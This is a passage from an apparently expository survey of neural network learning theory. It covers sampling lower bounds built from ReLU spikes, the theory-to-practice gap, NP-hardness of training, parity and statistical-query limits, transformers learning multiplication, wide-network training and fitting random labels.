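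$$\Lambda(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1),$$

which is 1 at $t=0$ and 0 wherever $|t|\ge1$. With several inputs, put one tent over each coordinate and add one more unit:

$$S(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Lambda\big(M(x_j-y_j)\big)-(d-1)\Big).$$

At the centre $y$, all $d$ tents equal 1, so $S(y)=1$. If any coordinate of $x$ differs from the centre's by $1/M$ or more, its tent is zero, so the sum is at most $d-1$ and $S(x)=0$. With eight inputs, this network has 25 hidden units and at most 74 non-zero weights. Raising $M$ makes the spike narrower and changes the size of the weights but not their number.

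Dividing each axis of the eight-dimensional cube into ten parts gives $10^8$ cells of side 0.1. With $M=20$ and an output weight of 0.1, a spike of height 0.1 fits exactly inside one cell. An algorithm with 99,999,999 samples leaves at least one cell without a sample. If $g$ is a spike in that cell, then $g$ and $-g$ are both zero at every sample point, so the algorithm returns the same answer for both. They are 0.2 apart at the centre of the cell, so the answer is off by at least 0.1 for one of them. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 for networks with 74 weights, none larger than 20 in absolute value, therefore takes at least a hundred million samples. Halving the width of the spike multiplies the number of cells by 256.

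Choosing each point based on earlier values doesn't help, because every value so far is zero. Random points don't help either, because if the cube has at least twice as many cells as samples, any given set of points misses a spike of random sign in a random cell with probability at least one half.

The exact formula for $b$ comes from asking how tall a spike can be and still belong to $U_a$. Suppose the spike needs $n$ weights. Networks with fewer weights have to make do with something like the zero function, which misses the spike by its height $h$, so $h$ can be at most about $n^{-a}$. The limit on weight size also matters, because a network with $n$ weights of size at most 1 has a slope of at most $n^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$, and the slope of the spike is $hM$. Pushing both limits to the end gives

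$$h=n^{-a},\qquad M=n^{a+\lfloor L/2\rfloor},\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=M^{-a/(a+\lfloor L/2\rfloor)}.$$

$N$ samples can miss spikes with $M$ of order $N^{1/d}$, and for these spikes the height above is $N^{-b}$. If the weights may grow with $n$, the class contains taller spikes and $b$ is smaller.

Sampling on a regular grid achieves this rate, because the limit on slope keeps any two networks that nearly agree at the grid points close together between those points. In the worst case, then, no method for $U_a$ has a better rate than a grid.

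### Polynomials and smooth functions

Low-degree polynomials cannot make such spikes. A polynomial of degree 20 in one variable that is zero at 21 points is zero everywhere. By contrast, the network with 74 weights can be zero at nearly a hundred million given points and still equal 0.1 somewhere else.

Polynomials with $N$ coefficients approximate functions of $d$ inputs with $s$ bounded derivatives (a Sobolev class) to within order $N^{-s/d}$. By a classical result, $N$ samples are enough to recover these functions at the same rate, so for polynomials, samples can do as well as parameters. Runge's example shows that this requires a suitable method or suitable sample points. With eight inputs and 16 bounded derivatives, the exponent is $b=2$, whereas knowing only that networks approximate the target well never guarantees an exponent above $1/8$.

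Grohs and Voigtlaender make the same comparison in bits. For a Sobolev class, $N$ bits and $N$ samples both determine a function to an accuracy of order $N^{-s/d}$. For $U_a$, about $N$ bits are enough to describe a function to an accuracy of $N^{-a}$, apart from logarithmic factors, but $N$ samples give an accuracy of at best $N^{-1/d}$.

### Average error

The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap, is more forgiving than the uniform norm. A spike of height 1 that fills one $N$-th of the cube adds only $N^{-1/2}$ to it. For this error, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that $b$ is at most

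$$\frac12+\frac{a}{a+\lfloor L/2\rfloor},$$

which is below $3/2$ for every $a$, and that $b$ is at most $1/2$ if depth has no limit. Even for estimating a single number, the average of $f$ over the cube, no algorithm has a rate better than $N^{-2}$, or $N^{-1}$ with unlimited depth.

They also proved a positive result, which holds if depth grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. The idea is to count functions. A network with about $\varepsilon^{-1/a}$ weights describes any function in $U_a$ to accuracy $\varepsilon$, so at that accuracy the class contains only about $e^{\varepsilon^{-1/a}}$ different functions, again ignoring logarithms. If two functions have a mean squared difference of $\varepsilon$, then $N$ random points fail to reveal it with a probability of order $e^{-cN\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c$. The points therefore tell all such pairs apart once $N\varepsilon$ is well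 above $\varepsilon^{-1/a}$, which happens when $\varepsilon$ is of order $N^{-a/(a+1)}$. Taking the square root, any function in $U_a$ that fits all the samples has a root mean square error of order

$$N^{-a/(2a+2)}.$$

The exponent is $1/4$ for $a=1$ and approaches $1/2$ as $a$ grows, so a rate near $N^{-1/2}$ is possible in principle. The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, though the constant in front may. Finding a function in $U_a$ that fits every sample may take an impractical amount of computing, so the theorem does not give a fast algorithm.

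For networks of bounded depth, that left a wide range between $1/2$ and $3/2$. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, narrowed it. They measure error by averaging the $p$-th power of the gap and taking the $p$-th root, so $p=2$ is the root mean square, and they prove that

$$b\le\frac1p+\frac1d\cdot\frac{a}{a+\lfloor L/2\rfloor}.$$

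The new proof places a single spike at random instead of combining many tents as the earlier one did. Cubes of half-width $r=\tfrac14N^{-1/d}$ around the $N$ samples cover at most $N(2r)^d=2^{-d}$ of the volume, so a random position is further than $r$ from every sample with probability at least one half. A spike there fills about $1/N$ of the cube, which contributes the $1/p$, and the limit on its height contributes the other term.

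With 100 inputs and $p=2$, the new bound limits $b$ to less than 0.51. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 then requires more than 8,000 samples, whereas the older bound required only about 20. For large $a$ and many inputs, the new bound nearly matches the achievable rate of $1/2$. Grohs and colleagues leave open whether the $1/d$ term can be removed.

The result also extends to neural operators, which are networks whose input is a function. For example, a neural operator could take the temperature at every point of a room and predict its later values. Such an input has infinitely many dimensions, so the $1/d$ term disappears. The rate is at most $1/p$, and in the uniform norm it is zero.

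### The experiments behind the theorems

The name "theory-to-practice gap" goes back to experiments in Adcock and Dexter's *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation with deep neural networks* (2020). They trained fully connected ReLU networks of many widths and depths on known functions of one to eight variables. The training data were exact values at random points, usually no more than about 1,000, and they repeated each run on 20 independent sets of points. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, because it did best among the optimisers they tried, and measured the root mean square error on a separate set of up to 1.9 million points.

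The competitor was a polynomial method called compressed sensing. It starts from about 3,000 candidate polynomials and looks for a combination that fits the samples with a small weighted sum of absolute coefficients, which favours combinations of few polynomials. (It had some help: Adcock and Dexter set its tolerance for misfit using the true coefficients, which a practitioner would not know.)

The clearest gap appeared on the smooth function $e^{-(\cos x_1+\dots+\cos x_8)/64}$, where compressed sensing reached nearly eight correct digits and no network got beyond three. The stopping rule explains part of this. In single precision, training ended once the mean squared error on the samples reached $5\times10^{-7}$, a typical error of about 0.0007. In the runs repeated in double precision, with a tolerance a billion times smaller, networks still typically failed to get beyond four digits on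 very smooth functions.

Some of the trained networks had spikes of the kind the later proof uses. One with 20 hidden layers of 200 units fitted noise-free samples of a one-variable function to the required tolerance but had a sharp spike near $x=0.2334$. A network with 800 units per layer had several spikes.

Networks outperformed polynomials on rougher targets. On a less smooth function of eight variables, the polynomials had an error of about 0.02 and the best networks about a fifth of that. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a slanted plane, the polynomials did not converge with two or more inputs, while the networks reached at most two digits of accuracy. In theory, networks can do much better on such functions. If the plane is perpendicular to an axis, five non-zero weights are enough to make the average error as small as desired, provided one of them can be large enough. The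 weights in the trained networks never grew that large.

The gap that these experiments found differs from the one in Grohs and Voigtlaender's theorem, although they present the theorem as a proof of it. On the smooth function of eight variables, compressed sensing was accurate to eight digits with the same number of samples, so the samples contained enough information. The networks failed because of how training chose among the functions that nearly fit. The theorem is about what no algorithm can do, so it does not explain a failure on a problem where another algorithm succeeded.

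Adcock and Dexter also proved that the gap they saw can be closed in principle. For analytic functions (very smooth functions that equal their Taylor series near each point), some network architecture and training procedure matches the guarantee for compressed sensing with the same number of samples. The network works by approximating polynomials, so it does as badly as polynomials on functions with jumps.

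### What the theorems assume

Grohs and Voigtlaender write that their findings "disqualify" deep learning where high uniform accuracy is needed, at least if we know only that networks approximate the target well. But the lower bounds hold for every algorithm, so polynomials and splines fail on $U_a$ too. Classical methods do better only when the user knows more about the target, such as a bound on its derivatives, and that knowledge can also guide the design of a network. Standard regularisation does not replace this knowledge, because limiting the sum of the squared weights leaves the bounds qualitatively unchanged.

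The bounds also concern only the worst function in the class, not a typical one, and their constants are small. In Grohs and Voigtlaender's proof, the constant in front of $N^{-b}$ shrinks exponentially as $a$ grows. For large $a$, the theorem therefore limits how fast the error can fall in the long run, but the minimum error it guarantees at ordinary sample sizes may be tiny.

*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the curse of dimensionality for smoothness classes can be avoided only by choosing a different class or assuming more structure in the target. Some theorists therefore want an approximation theorem to count only if it comes with a bound on the number of samples needed for learning, a requirement called statistically meaningful approximation.

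Schneider, Ullrich and Vybíral (2025), in *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations*, show what a stronger assumption can achieve. They ask how well a network can do if an algorithm has to build it from function values alone. For functions of one variable in Sobolev classes with $s$ between $1/2$ and $1$, such networks match the best rate that any method can reach from the same number of linear measurements. For many inputs they turn to relatives of Barron's class, in which the strength of each wave, weighted by its frequency to a power $s$ below 1, has a bounded sum. A root mean square error of $\varepsilon$ then takes a number of random samples of order

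$$d\,\varepsilon^{-2}\log^3(1/\varepsilon),$$

with a constant that does not depend on $d$, so doubling the number of inputs only doubles the sample. Their method resembles compressed sensing, with zigzag versions of sines and cosines in place of polynomials. ReLU networks reproduce these zigzags exactly.

Under this assumption, spikes that the samples miss can still cause error in the uniform norm. A smooth spike of half-width $1/M$ belongs to the class if its height is at most of order $M^{-s}$, so $N$ samples can miss a spike with a height of order $N^{-s/d}$. With $d=8$ inputs and $s=1/2$, cutting the guaranteed uniform error tenfold takes at least about $10^{16}$ times as many samples.

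## Whether training can find the approximating model

Many of the guarantees so far assume a learner who always finds the function that fits the data best. Density guarantees that good weights exist, and an approximation rate gives the size of network that contains them, but somebody still has to compute them. The usual method is gradient descent. It starts from random weights $\theta$ and repeats the step

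$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla R_n(\theta_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla R_n$ gives the rate at which the loss on the sample changes with each weight, so a step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, fitting $y=wx$ to the single example $(1,2)$ gives the squared loss $(w-2)^2$. Its slope at $w=0$ is $-4$, so with $\eta=0.1$ the first step moves $w$ from $0$ to $0.4$. Each later step also covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 2.

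That loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so small steps always reach it. The loss of a network with a hidden layer can have long flat stretches and low points that are not the lowest. Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from all the data, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch, sometimes a single example.

### Exact fitting is NP-hard

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, considered all algorithms, not only gradient descent. Their network has two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds reproduce the labels of a given set of examples. If the output unit outputs yes only when both hidden units do, the problem is whether two flat cuts can mark off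 a wedge that contains every "yes" point and no "no" point.

Deciding whether a network of threshold units has weights that classify every training example correctly is NP-complete. A proposed set of weights can be checked quickly, but a polynomial-time algorithm that always settled the question would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. For a single threshold unit, linear programming can find such weights in polynomial time, if any exist.

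A single rectified unit $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ is equally easy if some weights fit it perfectly, because the conditions on $w$ are again linear. It becomes hard when no weights fit perfectly and the task is to minimise the squared error. Two papers proved this independently, *An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network* (2018) and *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018). The latter starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets from a given collection that together contain every element. In slightly simplified form, give the unit one weight $w_S$ for each set $S$ and two extra weights $u$ and $v$, and choose a tiny $\varepsilon$. The training examples demand

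$$\max(0,u)=1,\qquad \max(0,v)=\varepsilon,\qquad \max(0,v+w_S)=\varepsilon\ \text{ for each set } S,$$

$$\max\Big(0,\;u+\sum_{S\ni e}w_S\Big)=0\ \text{ for each element } e.$$

The first two examples hold $u$ near 1 and $v$ near $\varepsilon$. The example for each element $e$ then forces at least one set containing $e$ to have a clearly negative weight. On that set's own example the unit outputs 0 instead of $\varepsilon$, which adds $\varepsilon^2$ to the squared error. If $k$ sets cover all the elements, giving them weight $-1$ and the other sets weight 0 makes the total squared error exactly $k\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, no weights can do better than the smallest cover, so minimising the error solves the set cover problem.

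Having few inputs makes training easier only to a limited extent. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) shows that the time needed to train a single rectified unit with $d$ inputs grows at least as fast as a power of the sample size, with an exponent proportional to $d$. This assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than $P \neq NP$.

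These results all concern worst cases, and nobody expects real data such as crop yields to encode a set cover problem. NP-hardness also rules out a fast algorithm only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no polynomial-time algorithm. That question was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems. Exact fitting is often not the goal, and *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) points out that the complexity papers on training do not address overfitting.

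### Parity

Gradient descent can fail even when a small network represents the target, a small sample identifies it and another algorithm finds it quickly. The standard example is parity. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset $S$ of the positions is even or odd:

$$\chi_S(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i}.$$

A network with one hidden layer can compute this. Let $s$ be the number of ones in $S$, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. The zigzag

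$$1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)+\cdots$$

equals 1 at even $s$ and $-1$ at odd $s$, and it needs only as many units as $S$ has positions.

Identifying the right subset also takes few examples. A wrong subset agrees with a random example half the time, so it matches all 40 examples with probability $2^{-40}$. With $d=30$ there are about a billion subsets, and the chance that any wrong one matches all 40 is below one in a thousand. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 with one unknown per position, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, can find the right subset from 40 equations in 30 unknowns almost instantly.

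To see why gradient descent does so badly, take the squared loss $\tfrac12(f_\theta(x)-\chi_S(x))^2$, averaged over all inputs. Write $g$ for the derivative of the network's output $f_\theta(x)$ with respect to one weight. The corresponding entry of the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_\theta\,g]-\mathbb{E}[\chi_S\,g],$$

and only the second term depends on the target. Different parities are uncorrelated: if $S$ and $T$ differ, some position belongs to only one of them, and flipping that bit reverses the sign of $\chi_S\chi_T$, so the product averages to zero. Since $\chi_S^2=1$, the $2^d$ parities are orthonormal. Bessel's inequality limits the sum of the squared overlaps of $g$ with orthonormal functions to $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, so

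$$\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_S\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi_S\,g]\big)^2\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{2^d}.$$

With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on $S$ is typically 33,000 times smaller than $g$. A batch of $B$ random examples adds noise of about $1/\sqrt B$ times the size of $g$, so detecting this signal takes batches of around a billion examples. With 100 bits, the signal is $10^{15}$ times smaller than $g$ and is lost to rounding error in single-precision arithmetic. Gradient descent therefore follows almost the same path for nearly every $S$ and ends at almost the same function, which by the same inequality is uncorrelated with nearly all parities. The argument does not depend on the architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help.

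Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved the general form of this bound and tested it by training a network to compute the parity of a random subset of $d$ input bits. The network had one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, several times more than a parity needs. Training worked with 5 input bits, but with 30, accuracy was still no better than random guessing when they stopped after about 50,000 steps. The bound also covers smoother targets, such as a periodic function of $v\cdot x$, where $v$ is a hidden vector and $x$ is Gaussian.

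In a second experiment they built a small parity problem into an image task. Each input was $k$ black-and-white images, each showing a slanted line. The label was the product of $k$ signs, each recording whether one line sloped up or down. A network trained only on the product learned the task for one and two images, but failed completely for three after 20,000 steps. When they also trained on the slope of each line, the same kind of network reached a good solution within 2,500 steps for every $k$ they tried. Both networks could represent the solution, so the difference came from the training signal.

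### Averages and individual examples

Michael Kearns introduced a model in 1993 that covers most learning algorithms in use. In this model, a *statistical-query* algorithm can request the average of any bounded function $q(x,y)$ over the whole distribution, but it has no access to individual examples. Each answer is accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. Gradient descent with a large batch fits the model because a gradient is a list of such averages.

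By the same inequality, at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have an overlap larger than $\tau$ with any one query. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, each query can therefore test at most that many of the $2^d$ possibilities. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, identifying the subset takes about $10^{24}$ queries. Gaussian elimination needs little more than 100 examples because it uses each label exactly, but it fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. No efficient algorithm for noisy parity is known, and the security of some cryptographic schemes depends on there being none.

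Parities of a few bits are easier. If $S$ has $k$ positions, there are only $\binom dk$ candidates, and the average squared overlap is at most $\mathbb{E}[g^2]/\binom dk$. For $d=30$, there are 27,405 candidates when $k=4$ and 155 million when $k=15$, a typical size for a random subset.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained a wide range of networks on such sparse parities with up to 30 bits, of which up to four mattered. The networks included some with a single sinusoidal unit and some with 1,000 ReLU units. SGD solved every combination within 100,000 steps, by the lenient standard that at least a fifth of 25 runs succeed for at least one learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as $d$ to a power proportional to $k$, close to the minimum for statistical-query algorithms. The exponent increased on larger problems.

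For most of each run the error stayed at the level of guessing, and then it dropped suddenly. No run out of a million finished early, as some would if training were a blind search. The gradient of a single unit shows what happens during the plateau. With 49 bits coded as $\pm1$, the parity $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the bits at the positions in $S$. For a unit $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ with equal weights, the target-dependent part of the gradient for weight $i$ is the average of $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$, counting inputs on which the unit is off as zero. If $S$ has two positions and $i$ is one of them, $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ is the other relevant bit, and the average is 0.057. If $i$ is irrelevant, it is a product of three bits, and the average has size 0.0012. The two relevant weights therefore grow faster from the first step, although the error has not yet dropped. With four relevant bits the two averages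 shrink to 0.0012 and 0.00008, and it takes hundreds of thousands of examples to detect even the larger one. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two averages a Fourier gap and use it to prove that networks with one hidden layer learn sparse parities. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) later reached the statistical-query limit with a version of SGD that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry.

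It is tempting to blame bad local minima for the failure on large parities. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied models that combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications and can represent every parity. For any target that such a model can represent, they proved that from every non-optimal point some path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill. The obstacle is flatness. In the simplest case, the model multiplies all the products $w_ix_i$, the target is the product of all $d$ bits (again $\pm1$), and the loss is

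$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^d w_i\Big)^2.$$

With 30 bits and every weight at 0.1, each entry of the gradient is about $10^{-29}$. Gradient descent moves in the right direction from there, but it will not reach the solution in any practical amount of time.

### When shallow networks cannot make a start

Parity is hard partly because the learner doesn't know which of many functions it has to learn. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can also fail on a single, fully specified function. They use labels $\pm1$ and the loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, so always answering 0 gives a loss of 1. A class *weakly approximates* a target if some member has a loss below 1 by a margin that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial, so that member may be barely better than always answering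 0.

Their theorem says that if networks with three layers (two hidden layers and the output) cannot weakly approximate a target, then gradient descent on a deep network, started from standard random weights, cannot learn it in a polynomial number of steps. At the start, the derivative of the deep network with respect to any weight is a function of the input with a moderate slope, and three-layer networks can approximate any such function. If no three-layer network correlates noticeably with the target, none of the derivatives does either, so the gradient is close to zero. The resulting step is tiny and leaves the weights where the same argument applies.

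The triangle function, which earlier showed how depth saves units, is such a target. Apply it $m$ times and replace each value by $1$ or $-1$ according to whether it exceeds $1/2$. The result is a square wave that changes sign at intervals of $2^{-m}$. Its overlap with a function $g$ of slope at most $L$ is tiny, because neighbouring intervals have opposite signs and $g$ hardly changes between them:

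$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\,\text{wave}\cdot g\,]\big|\le\tfrac12\,L\,2^{-m}.$$

For $m=40$ and $L=1000$, this is less than $10^{-9}$. A network with 40 layers of two units can produce the sawtooth behind this wave exactly, but the gradient at an ordinary random start is almost zero. Malach and colleagues also give a lower bound on the loss of shallower networks. For $m=100$, every network with ten layers of 100 units has a loss of at least 0.9999.

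The theorem assumes exact averages over the whole distribution and a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU. The width of its three-layer networks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem is informative only when that number is small and fixed. It does not cover Eldan and Shamir's earlier example, a function that two hidden layers can represent with far fewer neurons than one, because networks with one hidden layer seem able to approximate that function weakly. It was still unknown when the paper was written whether deeper networks can learn the function to high accuracy.

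Their result for statistical-query algorithms is sharper. An efficient algorithm of this kind can weakly learn a class of targets if and only if some fixed list of polynomially many features, combined linearly with bounded weights, weakly approximates every target in the class. If such a list exists, the algorithm can query the target's overlap with each feature and return the best one. To prove the converse, suppose we run the algorithm and answer every query as if the labels were coin tosses. The queries it makes, together with the function it returns, form a fixed list. If a target overlapped with nothing on this list, the coin-toss answers would be accurate enough for that target too. The algorithm would then return the same function, which doesn't overlap with the target, and so fail to learn it. Parities are not weakly learnable in this way because no polynomial-size list of features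 overlaps with all of them. The theorem covers only the first small gain over guessing. After that, a network may do far better than any fixed list of features.

### One example at a time

SGD with a batch of one is not a statistical-query algorithm, and this can greatly affect what it can learn. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if any polynomial-time algorithm can learn a distribution of yes/no functions from polynomially many examples, then SGD can learn it to essentially the same accuracy on some network of polynomial size. The network and its starting weights do not depend on which function is to be learned. The network is constructed so that training it with SGD runs the other algorithm. An update on a single example can write that example into the weights, and later updates carry out the computation. The construction still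 works when each update includes a small amount of noise, and it learns parities.

Full-batch descent cannot do this. Abbe and Sandon proved that, for parities on $d$ bits with $d$ large enough, its accuracy stays within $2^{-d/10}$ of one half. The result holds for any network of polynomial size and any starting weights, provided that descent takes fewer than $2^{d/10}$ steps and each step includes Gaussian noise with a variance of at least $2^{-d/10}$. With 300 bits, those limits are about a billion steps and a variance of one billionth. Abbe and Sandon explain that averaging mixes together the details of single examples, which are needed to identify a parity. The theorem requires some noise because, with exact arithmetic, one could design starting weights that amplify even a tiny signal.

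Together with the older density theorems, the positive result makes SGD on neural networks universal in a computational sense too. But it has little bearing on ordinary practice, since the network is built specifically to imitate an algorithm that already learns the task. The result mainly shows that nobody can prove SGD on neural networks fails at some efficiently learnable task without restricting the network, its starting weights, the batch size or the noise. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained, some with a batch of one, took about as many steps as a statistical-query algorithm needs.

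### Learning to multiply

Training has also missed a solution that the network could represent on a more familiar task, multiplying whole numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. The network had two layers and trained on 80,800 examples, each consisting of two numbers and their product. Fewer than 1% of its answers were right, and a 12-layer network did no better. Accuracy on the training examples was also about 1%, so the problem was optimisation error, not too little data.

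Bai and colleagues trained the same two-layer network again with the intermediate steps of long multiplication written out between the question and the answer. They removed a few more symbols of these steps in each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The network then got 100% of the test products right without writing out any steps. Weights that let this network multiply therefore exist, but ordinary training did not find them.

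The network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, later learned the third from the end, and never learned the remaining four. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, but the fourth from the end depends on all eight of their digits. Computing it requires adding the relevant products of single digits and the carry from the previous column. Bai and colleagues added a second training signal that rewarded the network for predicting this running sum at each position, and accuracy rose to 99%. The same remedy had worked for the slanted lines.

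Bai and colleagues blame the failure on the difficulty of linking distant positions in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, blames the layout instead. Wei arranged the products of single binary digits in a grid, so that long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and trained a 321-parameter network to apply one local rule repeatedly. Trained on numbers of up to 6 bits, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it. The experiment shows how much the right structure helps, but it does not cleanly test Wei's diagnosis, because Wei also supplied the correct next state of the grid at every step and an input marking each cell as odd or even. Ordinary training does not always fail as badly as it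 did in the small networks of Bai and colleagues, who cite an earlier result in which a two-billion-parameter language model reached 95% on the task after fine-tuning.

Current systems do much better when they can work in steps. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) found that the accuracy of several model families fell steeply as the numbers got longer, often to nearly zero beyond about five digits by five. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had each got all 35 answers right in an informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), including products of two nine-digit numbers, which no model had managed in May 2025.

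Small models still struggle with multiplication when they answer directly. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five such models nearly 17,000 problems of up to three by four digits, and accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. When Qwen3.5-2B, one of the five, got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the correct parity 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance.

### Why very wide networks often train well

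In practice, gradient descent usually does reach a low loss on the sample, even for arbitrary labels. Ni and colleagues, for example, trained ordinary networks on randomly labelled digits, and the networks fitted every label. Hardness theorems such as Blum and Rivest's apply to networks whose size is fixed in advance, and extra units make fitting much easier. With as many hidden units as examples, one can usually choose the hidden weights at random, keep them fixed, and solve linear equations for output weights that match all the labels.

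Training all the weights of a very wide network is nearly as easy. Consider

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),\qquad a_j=\pm1,$$

with a smooth $\sigma$, and move each $w_j$ by about $1/\sqrt N$ in the direction that helps. The $N$ small changes add up to a change of order $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot N\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}=1$ in the output, which is enough to fit a label. The curvature of $\sigma$ contributes only $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot N\cdot\frac1N=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$, or about 1% of that for 10,000 units. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear function of its weights while it trains, and its squared loss is almost a bowl. Theorists have turned this into convergence proofs, but the proofs usually require networks far wider than those in use. Furman and colleagues make a similar complaint about proofs that wide networks have no bad valleys.

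Width alone does not explain why training succeeds, because gradient descent fails to learn parities even with wide networks. The target must also give gradient descent an initial signal, as the theorem of Malach and colleagues requires. Many targets of practical interest clearly do. On MNIST, for example, a linear classifier gets about 90% of digits right, so a network receives a strong signal from the first step.

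A network that stays in this nearly linear regime can fit a sample without learning the target at all. The trained network is its starting function plus a weighted sum of $n$ fixed functions, one for each example. By Bessel's inequality, the average squared overlap of a random parity with the space these functions span is at most $n/2^d$. So for a typical subset, a network that perfectly fits 40 examples of a 30-bit parity has a mean squared error over all inputs of almost exactly 1 or more, no better than always answering 0. With a million examples, the error is still at least about 0.999.

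## Inductive bias: which of the fitting functions is chosen

Every polynomial $x+c\,x(1-x)$ passes through the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Its value at $x=\tfrac12$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac c4$, which can be any number depending on $c$, and nothing in the two examples favours one $c$ over another.

If a dense class contains all sums and multiples of its members, as the class of networks of unlimited width does, then for any continuous function $f$ that passes through the $n$ sample points, some member passes exactly through the same points and stays as close to $f$ as we like everywhere else. To see why, choose members $p_1,\dots,p_n$ such that $p_i$ is close to 1 at $x_i$ and close to 0 at the other sample points. The $n\times n$ matrix of their values at the sample points is close to the identity, so it has an inverse, and combinations of the $p_i$ can produce any $n$ values exactly. Now take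 a member within $\delta$ of $f$. It misses each label by at most $\delta$, and adding a combination of the $p_i$ with coefficients of order $\delta$ removes the misses. The $p_i$ do not depend on $\delta$, so the corrected function approaches $f$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

Density guarantees that some wide network fits every training image in a collection but mislabels every test image, and that another labels both sets correctly. A learner's inductive bias determines which of these networks it chooses, and so whether it succeeds.

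### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce both kinds of network. They trained several networks on 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on a copy of the training pictures with random labels. The figures below are percentages of correct answers from networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the pictures.

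| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.2 million | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

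Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network still fit 95.2% of about 1.2 million random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any $n$ labels on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. Their construction uses a direction $a$ in which all the inputs have different projections $z_1<z_2<\dots<z_n$. Unit $j$ outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x-b_j)$, with the threshold $b_j$ just below $z_j$, so it is zero on the first $j-1$ examples and positive on example $j$. One can therefore set the output weights in order, each fitting one more label without changing the network's output on earlier examples. For the CIFAR-10 training set this takes 103,072 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

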